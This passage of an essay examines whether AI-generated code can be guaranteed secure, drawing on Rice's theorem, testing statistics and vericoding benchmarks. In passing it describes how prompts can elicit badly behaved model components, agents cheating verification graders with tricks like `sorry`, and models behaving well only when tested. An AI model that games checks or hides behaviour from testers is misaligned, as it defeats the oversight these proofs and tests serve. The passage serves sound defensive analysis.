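A more promising approach is to restrict the model to a language in which every program is safe. At each step, the software gives zero probability to any token that would take the program outside the language. Suppose the model can write only page templates, in a language whose only command for putting a value into a page also escapes it. Every template can then have a positive probability without any risk that a visitor's name will run as a script. This guarantee covers all prompts and samples, but only one flaw. A template could still greet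 one visitor with another's name, and sites whose staff write names as HTML badges couldn't use the language. General-purpose languages offer only part of this protection, as the vulnerable Rust programs in Flood's test show.

### Rice's theorem

Instead of restricting the language, a developer could let the model write anything and have another program check the result. Rice's theorem, from 1953, seems to rule this out. It is about non-trivial semantic properties. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than on its text, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never puts a visitor's script into a page" is semantic, while "contains the word `eval`" is a property of the text that a simple search can check.

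Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs, meaning that no algorithm can finish on every program and always give the right answer. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof written for Rocq, a tool that checks mathematical proofs.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a short proof that uses a program designed to contradict the checker. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker called `is_secure`, and that an attacker can supply the name in this function:

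```php
function welcome($name) {
    if (is_secure(own_source())) {
        return 'Welcome, ' . $name;
    }
    return 'Welcome, ' . htmlspecialchars($name);
}
```

The function passes its own source code to the checker and then does the opposite of the checker's result. If the checker returns "secure", the function inserts the name unescaped, which makes the function insecure. If the checker returns "insecure", the function escapes the name and is secure. The checker is wrong either way, so it isn't perfect. The proof works for any checker, because a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own source code.

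Nobody would write this function in practice, but the difficulty also arises in programs that don't refer to themselves. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) proves the theorem from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A welcome function could first run some other program, ignore the result, and then insert the name unescaped. An attacker could exploit it only if the other program stops. A perfect security checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

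*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to automated code review and to checking whether AI systems behave as intended, and argues that guarantees in these areas can never be total. That is correct if a total guarantee means the right verdict on every program. But a code-generating model doesn't have to release every program it writes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases, and a generator can restrict itself to programs that a checker can decide.

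### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot prove

A filter can be wrong by accepting insecure code or by rejecting secure code, and a conditional guarantee forbids only the first mistake. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters that enforce a policy on the output of a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if some algorithm can decide the policy. They also prove that if no algorithm can, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs blocks infinitely many permitted ones too.

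The last part is simple to prove. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, someone could correct them all with a list of exceptions. The result would be a perfect filter, which can't exist for such a policy.

A checker could block infinitely many secure programs without inconveniencing anyone. Every secure welcome function has infinitely many longer versions that do some pointless calculation first, and the checker could reject nearly all of them. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate.

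Real models also have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many programs. In principle, a table could list whether each one is secure, and Rice's theorem would not apply. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ sequences of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could build the table.

Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a generator from guaranteeing a stated property $\varphi$ of the programs it releases. The model writes a program, and a checker searches for a proof that the program has the property. If the checker finds one, the software releases the program. If it doesn't, or runs out of time, the software discards the program and the model tries again. The model still assigns positive probability to programs without the property, but none of them can reach the user as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs.

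If a system releases only code that passes a checker, some users may get nothing. If each attempt independently passes with probability $a$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-a)^k$. With $a = 30\%$ and ten attempts, that is about 3%. For some requests $a$ may be close to zero, and a checker that rejects everything is no more useful than a model that always refuses.

People may also have to help with the proofs. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that no prover can be fully automatic for every program because of Rice's theorem. Users of its prover have to supply loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats, and non-experts find these hard to write. A generator can instead have the model write the proof along with the code.

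Amer and colleagues also describe a monitor that doesn't need to predict what a program will do. It watches the program run and stops it just before a forbidden action, such as opening a file outside the intended directory. The monitor enforces the rule exactly if it sees every action, can stop each one and always recognises a forbidden one. However, it doesn't fix the program, and a program that it stops doesn't complete its task.

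### The bounds of Wolf and colleagues

The softmax argument leaves open the possibility that insecure code is so unlikely after every prompt that nobody will ever see it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which this can't be true. They assume that every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

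$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. For code, $P_-$ might write like a careless programmer and $P_+$ like a careful one. The theorem needs two more assumptions:

- The average score of $P_-$ is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the average logarithm of the ratio is greater than some $\beta > 0$.

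Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The theorem guarantees one with a length, in sentences, of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The reason is Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the badly behaved part against the well-behaved one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

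The first fraction is fixed, but the second can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so a long enough prompt can outweigh $\alpha$, however small it is.

In experiments with LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ could be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. If $\beta = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the bound is $(20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10$, or about 2.4 sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 sentences, as would generating 1,000 answers and always choosing the one with the best score.

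Alignment tuning may even shorten the bound. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times higher for a tuned model than for one that was only pretrained. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning makes a behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

These estimates concern behaviours like agreeableness, not insecure code. The experiments also couldn't separate a model into its two parts, so they used specially tuned models in place of those parts.

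The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may look. The paper's abstract applies the result to "any behavior that has a finite probability", though only within the limits of the framework. Suppose a model fails to escape a name 1% of the time, at random, whatever the prompt contains. Insecure code then has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no component that persistently writes insecure code. Such a component would keep a fixed weight $\alpha$, whereas this model's chance of writing $n$ insecure functions in a row is $0.01^n$, which shrinks towards zero.

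Real models are not like that. Copilot's mistakes in 2021 clearly depended on whether the surrounding code was secure, which is consistent with a mixture.

The other assumptions are harder to apply to code. Even a careless programmer will sort a list of dates safely, so $P_-$ would not behave badly after every prompt. The welcome function has no single security score, because its security depends on the caller. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more complicated in reality than in their framework. They also note that their result covers only the next sentence after the prompt, and that they did not analyse methods that change a model's activations, such as SCS-Code.

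They see a limit on prompt length as a possible safeguard, since the theorem does not apply to prompts shorter than its bound. But if the bound is only a few sentences, such a limit would make a coding agent useless, because the agent needs to read whole files.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions about how far an adversary can shift a model's output. Neither result rules out a conditional guarantee, because both concern what the model generates rather than what the surrounding software releases. Software that picks the best of 1,000 answers always releases one, even if all are insecure, while a proof checker can reject all 1,000. With a proof checker in place, an attacker who finds the right prompt could stop the model from delivering a program, but could not make the software release one that lacks the proved property.

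### What a clean test can show

A developer might give up on proof and simply test a model until the remaining risk is negligible. If the true rate of insecure code is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a model's rate of insecure programs is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the rate after $n$ trials rises to about $4.7/n$, and testers need about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. A model with a rate of one in a million would still write about 1,000 insecure programs in a billion. No number of trials brings the bound to zero, so testing can't establish an unconditional guarantee.

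The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every flaw. If they catch only a share $\rho$ of insecure programs, the bound becomes $3/(\rho n)$. In Dai and colleagues' small manual check, CodeQL caught 2 of 21 vulnerable programs. If that share held generally, three million clean CodeQL scans would show only that the rate of insecure programs was below about 1 in 95,000.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft control software long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system at that limit fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

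They also considered two shortcuts, one of which is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. For one real program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The same caution applies to checking generated code with several scanners or models. Two checkers that each miss 1% of flaws will both miss the same flaw only 1 time in 10,000 if their misses are independent,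 but models trained on similar code may well miss the same flaws.

Code generation is easier to test than a flight control system in one respect, because a developer can generate millions of programs in parallel. Three million trials may therefore be feasible. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. Judging whether each program is secure is the hard part, and Butler and Finelli similarly note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

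Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test record means for the future. For someone with no other knowledge of a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, they calculate that the chance of it running for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If the test is the only evidence, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running that many more without failing. Likewise, a model that has written three million programs without a flaw has a 50% chance of writing another three million without one, and about a 0.3% chance of writing another billion. Someone with good reasons to trust the model, independent of the test, could be more confident.

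A developer's past successes don't provide much extra confidence either. If a development process has met its target $n$ times out of $n$, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successful versions of a model, the ninth would have a 90% chance of success. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

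Testing is still useful. A rate below one in a million would be a huge improvement on today's models, and it might be good enough for software where a single flaw does little harm.

### When the mix of requests changes

A bound from testing applies only to the mix of requests that the testers used. If they try three million requests and find no insecure code, the overall rate is below one in a million. But if only 3,000 of those requests (0.1%) involve putting a user's text on a web page, the tests show only that the rate for that type of request is below one in a thousand. For a company that builds websites, and half of whose requests are of this type, the bound is about 500 in a million.

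More generally, let $f(x)$ be the chance that request $x$ leads to insecure code, let $Q$ be the distribution of requests in the test, and let $Q'$ be the distribution in use. If no request is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$\sum_x Q'(x)\, f(x) \;\le\; M \sum_x Q(x)\, f(x)$$

In the example, web page requests went from 0.1% to 50%, so $M$ is 500. If people start sending requests that could never have appeared in the test, $M$ is infinite and there is no longer a useful bound. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that ordinary software's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another.

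Testers can reduce this problem by testing each type of request separately and concentrating on the risky ones. Three million clean trials on web page requests would give a bound of one in a million for that type, however common it later became. But this works only if later requests of each type resemble those tested.

An attacker has no reason to keep requests similar to those used in testing, and can send the same rare request every time. The bound can also fail without an attacker if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a finite set of test results may then fit both a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in tests.

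## Code generated with a machine-checked proof

A proof about a particular program still holds when the mix of requests changes, unlike a bound from testing. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a system from releasing only programs that come with such a proof. How much the proofs help security depends on which properties they cover and which assumptions they rely on.

### From specification to accepted code

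Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this way of working "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. It has five steps:

1. Somebody writes a specification in a formal language. It usually consists of a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.
2. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
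3. A simple script checks that the model hasn't changed the specification or used a command that skips part of the proof.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof. If it finds a gap, the model gets the error message and tries again.
5. The system releases the program if the checker accepts the proof. If the model runs out of attempts, the system releases nothing.

The third step is necessary because proof languages let programmers leave proofs unfinished while they work. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, since anything follows from a false statement. A model could also change the postcondition to "true", which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues block all of these. They also prepared for a model opening a comment in one part of its answer and closing it in another, which would have hidden the specification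 in between, but no model did this.

The guarantee applies to the accepted program, not to the model. The property that the checker has confirmed holds even if the model makes mistakes, an attacker wrote the prompt, or somebody trained the model to insert flaws on a cue. But a model trained or prompted to insert flaws could still do so wherever the specification doesn't constrain the program.

### Reading from an array

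Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. As Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) explain in *AxDafny*, a programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. This method looks up a bank balance:

```dafny
method ReadBalance(balances: array<int>, i: int) returns (b: int)
  requires 0 <= i < balances.Length
  ensures b == balances[i]
{
  b := balances[i];
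}
```

An array of ten balances has positions 0 to 9. In C, a program that reads position 12 may get whatever is next in memory, which could be a password. Dafny turns the danger into a logical statement and gives it to an automatic solver:

$$\forall\, \text{balances}, i:\quad 0 \le i < \text{Length} \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < \text{Length}$$

This is trivially true. Without the `requires` line, the statement would be that every integer is a valid position, and Dafny would reject the method because $i$ could be −1. Dafny also checks every call to the method in verified code, and rejects the calling code unless it can prove the position is in range.

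Loops take more work, because the solver can't go through every possible number of repetitions. Breen and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$, with the postcondition $s = n(n+1)/2$. The programmer, or the model, has to supply a loop invariant, here $s = i(i+1)/2$. It holds at the start, when $i$ and $s$ are both 0. Each repetition adds the next number, and

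$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2}$$

so the invariant still holds for the new value of $i$. When the loop ends, $i$ equals $n$, which gives the postcondition.

The proof for `ReadBalance` rules out reads outside the array, but it doesn't restrict who may call the method. A customer could read all ten balances by requesting positions 0 to 9, and each request would satisfy the precondition. A programmer could add a list of owners and require that `owners[i] == user`. Dafny would then require a proof of this condition for each call from verified code. But `user` is a number that the caller passes in, and the proof doesn't show that it belongs to the person making the request. If the caller is a web server written in another language, Dafny doesn't check the call.

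### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models on most of them. The models had five attempts at most tasks:

| | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean figures leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. A developer could achieve the results in the right-hand column by running nine models and using the checker to pick out a valid answer.

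Verus verifies Rust code, so its proofs must account for integer overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. In Lean, the model has to write out proof steps that Dafny's solver would often find by itself. *AlgoVeri* (2026) calls this a "search barrier", as opposed to the "syntax barrier" of Dafny and Verus.

Models have improved quickly since then. The Lean part of the benchmark includes CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems. The nine models together solved 13 of them (8%). In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave CLEVER to coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. About half of the problems had faulty specifications. The agents solved between 68% and 92% of the rest, so the best agent solved about 70 problems.

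Much of the progress comes from letting the model use the checker's feedback. Breen and colleagues' agent, AxDafny, produced verified solutions to 56.4% of 250 competition problems, with up to 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% with a single attempt at each. AxDafny's success rate was 75% on the easy problems but only 28% on the hard ones.

These are all short programs. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 whole repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and tested agents on them. An agent had 90 minutes to write all the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 repositories and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though Claude was often still writing proofs when time ran out. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, and most of its incomplete repositories had more than five left to prove. Ye and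 colleagues found that the unproved specifications often depended on a few shared facts about the whole repository that the agent had failed to discover. The grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications because of attempts to cheat.

Newer models may do much better. By the end of October 2026, four systems had reached 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Those proofs aren't about code, so the scores are evidence only that finding a proof is quickly getting easier.

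### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language gives a weaker guarantee that requires no specification and no proof from the model. In Python, Java or ordinary Rust, a program that tries to read position 12 of a ten-item array stops with an error instead of returning the neighbouring memory. The language enforces this for every program, including all those that a model might generate. (Rust has an `unsafe` keyword that lifts some restrictions, so a system that relied on this guarantee would have to reject code that uses it.)

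This would remove many of the flaws that Ji and colleagues found in C programs, but it would not address most of the other flaws found in tests so far. Veracode's tasks all use languages that normally prevent this kind of memory error, and the models in its latest round still failed 38% of them on average. In Flood's test, about 15% of the Rust programs were vulnerable, compared with at least a third of the Python programs. Python is also memory-safe, so memory safety can't explain that gap. An attacker who can trigger the out-of-range read can still stop the program, even if nothing leaks.

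### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, the software that picks the tokens allows only output that meets stated conditions. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wrote such conditions by hand for each of 91 coding tasks. Each condition is a keyword or short template that the program must contain. For a C program that adds 100,000,000 to a number from the user, the condition involves `INT_MAX`, the largest value an `int` can hold, because a program that avoids overflow will probably compare the number with it.

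They enforced the conditions with a form of beam sampling, which keeps several unfinished programs at once and extends the promising ones. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, the secure-and-correct rates were:

| CodeGen with beam sampling | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 33.8% |
| SVEN's secure prefix | 36.3% |
| Constraints | 51.3% |

Constraints produced about seven times the gain of SVEN and needed no training. Fu and colleagues also tested the constraints on five other open models. All five improved, and with constraints all six models did better than unconstrained GPT-4.

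However, the constraints helped the model a lot, because whoever wrote them knew which flaw each task was likely to produce. Fu and colleagues point out that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing them, but someone still has to recognise the danger in each new request. Constrained decoding also guarantees little. For example, a program can contain `INT_MAX` but make the comparison after the overflow has happened. When Dai and colleagues later re-tested the method, it sometimes made a model leave out the risky code altogether.

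### Specifications that accept wrong programs

A proof of the wrong property can pass every check. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) gives an example from an existing benchmark. The method is meant to calculate how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer be zero or more. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, yet a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

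DafnyCert looks for this kind of gap automatically. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert has Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output. To show that it is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different output. In one benchmark, a language model had been told to write some strong specifications and some weak ones. In files with a single method, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak.

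A specification is good for security if none of the outputs it allows would help an attacker. Even a weak specification can meet this standard. For example, requiring a browser to treat a visitor's name as text allows thousands of different greetings, all of them safe from injected scripts. A strong specification may allow exactly one output, but that output can still be wrong.

IronFleet, a verified distributed system, ignored duplicate requests, although its specification didn't require it to. According to Silva and colleagues, earlier researchers disabled this protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. In a payment system, a flaw like this could let an attacker repeat a payment by resending the request.

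Specifications also rarely limit how long a program may run. When Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified programs on the original competition tests, 32 of the 75 easy ones and 6 of the 52 medium ones passed. The rest all ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny produces slow Python code, but also because the agent had chosen simple, inefficient methods that were easier to verify. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with a program whose running time grows exponentially. Resource exhaustion was the largest group of flaws in Theori's scan of agent-built applications, and proofs like these wouldn't have prevented it.

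In real projects, someone has to write the specification from an ordinary bug report. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on those issues. About a quarter of its patches that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong for some input. Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. There was no improvement when the agent had to write its own specification, which usually captured only part of the required behaviour.

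Ma and colleagues report that 56% of these specifications passed their audit. But they also report failure rates of 51% for issues the agent resolved and 92% for issues it didn't, which would mean at most 49% passed overall. The figures may come from different runs, or 56% may be the failure rate. Either way, roughly half of the specifications were faulty.

### Libraries, timing and the checker

A verified fix in a real project calls functions that nobody has verified. Ma and colleagues replace each of these with an axiom, a statement assumed to be true in the proof. For the welcome function, an axiom could be that the output of PHP's escaping routine never contains a "<". They test each axiom by running the real function on many generated inputs, and they reject the axiom if a single result contradicts it.

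The verified fix is also in the verifier's language, while the project runs Python. For Lean, an agent translates the fix into Python, and the researchers compare this translation with the project's real code on at least 100,000 inputs. The guarantee for a real project therefore depends partly on ordinary testing, and the researchers call the translation "the weakest link in the guarantee". By the formula in the previous section, 100,000 inputs without a disagreement would show that the two versions differ on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs of the same kind, but an attacker will look for other kinds of input.

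Most proofs ignore how long each step takes. A specification for the Django password check from SusVibes might require the function to return "yes" exactly when the password is right, and the version that leaks usernames through its timing would satisfy it. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits explains in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* that most programming languages give programmers no way to state that code must take the same time for every input. Even if the source code is written to do so, the compiler may speed up one case and bring the leak back. Trail of Bits developed an extension to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to prevent this. A proof about source code also assumes that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes.

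Finally, the checker may be wrong, or the software around it may misread the result. Anyone who relies on a verified Dafny program has to trust Dafny's verifier and the compiler that translates the program into Python or another language. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post about adding another verified language to the tests, describes a simpler mistake. The author's script had once accepted programs for which the prover hadn't produced any checks, because it treated the absence of failed checks as success.

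Vero's grader and AxDafny also use a language model as part of the filter, to catch tricks that their fixed rules miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. This makes sense in a benchmark, but a system that promises a guarantee would again be relying on a model's judgement. It would be better to lock every definition that the specification uses.

### C integers in Python

Trail of Bits describes a case in which even the complete source code doesn't contain the information that a specification needs. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

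```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three models wrote a Python function that returns `n + 1`. On most computers, the largest C `int` is 2,147,483,647. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to that value, so the program might crash or the result might wrap around to a large negative number. Python's integers have no fixed limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models mentioned the difference.

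The article treats this as a failure of the models, which is a little harsh. Their translation matches the C function for every input where C defines the result. Whether it is right for the remaining input depends on what the original programmer had in mind:

| What the C programmer intended | What the Python function should do with 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| The number never gets that large | Anything, so `n + 1` is fine |
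| Other code relies on the result wrapping around | Return −2,147,483,648 |
| Overflow should count as an error | Stop with an error |

A model could write a program for any of the possible specifications and prove it correct, but no prover can determine which specification is the right one. That information might be in a design document, in the assembly code that one particular compiler produced, or only in the programmer's memory. In a function that calculates how much memory to reserve, the choice of specification could determine whether the code has a vulnerability.

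### Whether short specifications are easier to review

Defenders of verified code can reply that people have to check something either way, and that a short specification is easier to check than a long program. The reviewer doesn't need to read the proof, which can be much longer than the code. For GPT-5.5 in the Vero tests, the median repository ended with 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof.

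But the specifications in Vero aren't short. There are 63 per repository on average, and most of them probably take several lines, so a reviewer would often have more specification to read than code. Short specifications can be wrong too. CLEVER's problems are small, and people wrote its specifications by hand, yet Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 to be faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. An earlier automated test had found defects in only 18. However, coding agents found the 80, often while trying and failing to complete a proof, so agents can help reviewers find such faults.

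Access control is a good test of the reply, because the rules sound simple and agents often get them wrong in large applications. For a bank's website, the rule might be that customers can see only their own balances. For every request $r$ and account $a$:

$$\text{the response to } r \text{ reveals the balance of } a \;\Rightarrow\; \text{owner}(a) = \text{user}(r)$$

This one-line rule applies to the whole website. In the earlier example of an application with 300 permission checks, a proof of the rule would cover all of them. Reading one line is also much easier than reading 300 functions, so the reply is convincing so far.

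The rule is too strict for a real bank, though, because joint accounts have two owners and staff need to see balances when they handle complaints. Each exception makes the rule longer. If an exception is missing, customers or staff will complain, but one that is too broad may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. In Gnuboard7, for example, a user who managed one message board could sometimes edit another. The rule "only managers may edit other people's posts" would accept that program. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to notice that the rule should say "only managers of the same board".

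Sometimes a missing security rule can't be written as a specification of the existing code. Ye and colleagues illustrate their format with a small bank ledger, where one specification requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. The function that creates accounts receives an account number and the ledger, but not the user's identity, so no specification of that function alone can limit who may create an account. Somebody would first have to add that identity to the function's inputs.

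The word "reveals" is also hard to pin down. A page could leak a balance without displaying it, for example by listing customers from richest to poorest. The usual precise definition compares two states of the system, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in information that user $u$ may not see. The responses to any request $r$ from that user have to be identical:

$$s \sim_u s' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{response}(s, r) = \text{response}(s', r)$$

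This is still one line, and it rules out the sorted list. But it also rules out a sign-up page that tells visitors when a username is taken, because that response depends on an account they aren't allowed to see. The bank would have to decide whether to allow that leak and, if so, write the exception into the specification. A reviewer who reads only the formula could easily miss the problem.

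## Dividing responsibility among the model, the checks and the people

Most projects have no machine-checked proofs and rely on instructions, scanners and reviewers. A flaw can easily go undetected unless the project's owners decide who or what should catch it.

### Responsibilities in STPA

In STPA, a responsibility is the part of a system-level constraint that engineers assign one component to enforce. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The constraint is that the aircraft must slow down quickly enough after landing or abandoning a takeoff, and no single component can ensure this. The flight crew decides when to brake and takes over if the brake computer malfunctions. The computer applies the brakes when the crew asks for them, brakes automatically on landing, and pulses the brakes in a skid. The brakes only have to slow the wheels on command.

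A component's responsibilities determine what else it needs. A computer that pulses the brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, so the engineers must give it data such as the wheel speeds. The crew can take over from a faulty computer only if they have a warning that it is faulty and a way to switch it off. Leveson and Thomas point out that just drawing the control structure can expose mismatches, such as a component that issues commands without the feedback it needs to choose safe ones, or one that receives feedback it has no power to act on.

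This suggests that a component should be responsible only for what it can enforce. To enforce something, it needs the information to recognise the danger, the authority to prevent it, and feedback on whether its action worked.

The handbook describes what can happen when feedback is missing. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator left this movement out, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the movement, rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

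Under the test, a company can't avoid the duty to check the callers by withholding them from its coding agent. The duty passes to whoever decided what the agent could read, because that person has the authority to change it.

### "Never write insecure code" as the model's duty

Suppose a company makes its coding model solely responsible for never writing insecure code. For the welcome function from the first section, the model can fail every part of the test. It may lack information because it can't see the function's callers. It chooses the code, but it can't stop another programmer from adding a dangerous caller next year. An attack would probably come long after the session ended, and the model would get no feedback from it.

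A narrower duty passes the test. The model must escape the name unless the code it can read shows that the name is trustworthy, and it must write down any assumption it makes about the callers. The model has the relevant code and writes the line in question, and an agent can get feedback by running the code with a script as the name. This makes the duty sensible to assign, but the model may still fail to fulfil it in some samples.

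In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against relying on a single check. The paper is about the safety of agents, not the security of code. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms and check on the people there. The robot's software can compare its plan with the instruction before it starts. It can find out that one room is closed for a clinical procedure only by observing the building, and it can monitor its movements only while it is moving. Because this information becomes available at different stages, Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe agent needs at least three separate checks.

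The point about timing applies to code, because no check that runs when the model writes a function can account for a caller that doesn't exist yet. The number three applies less neatly, because a repository may contain both a function and its callers, and one check can then cover both.

### A division for the welcome function

To enforce the constraint from the hazard analysis, that no page may run a stranger's text as a script, a team could reasonably divide the work like this:

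| Part | Responsibility | What the team can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Read the available callers, escape the name by default, and record any assumptions | A lower rate of flaws, but no certainty about any one function |
| System prompt | Tell the model where the site escapes text and which fields may contain HTML | The model receives the rule in every session, but may not follow it |
| Static analyser | Block code in which it can trace a visitor's text to a page without escaping | The same verdict on the same code, for flaws that its rules cover |
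| Reviewing model | Compare the change with its callers and look for false assumptions | It will find some of the flaws that the first model missed |
| Human reviewer | Decide whether the recorded assumptions hold, and refuse the change if they don't | A named person has accepted the assumptions |
| Runtime limits | Stop the browser from running scripts that the site hasn't approved | Some protection even if every earlier part fails |

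Only the static analyser and the runtime limits could support a conditional guarantee, because they apply fixed rules to every case. The other parts can make flaws rarer, but the team can't say in advance which flaws they will catch.

The runtime limit in this example is a content security policy, which the server sends with each page to tell the browser which scripts it may run. In a strict policy, every approved script carries a random code that changes each time the page loads. An attacker's script doesn't have the code, so the browser ignores it. This protection is easy to lose, because a programmer trying to get an old page working again might allow all scripts. The policy also may not stop the fake login box described in the first section, because the box doesn't need a script.

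The human reviewer handles the question that depends most on facts outside the code. For example, if a site's staff write some names as HTML, someone has to find out whether visitors can write to the same field, and a reviewer can ask a colleague. Searching hundreds of lines for a missing function call is a worse use of the reviewer's time, since a static analyser can do much of that work.

A new caller needs the same checks, but if the analyser and the reviewers examine only the changed lines, they may never look at the welcome function again.

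### How much a better system prompt helps

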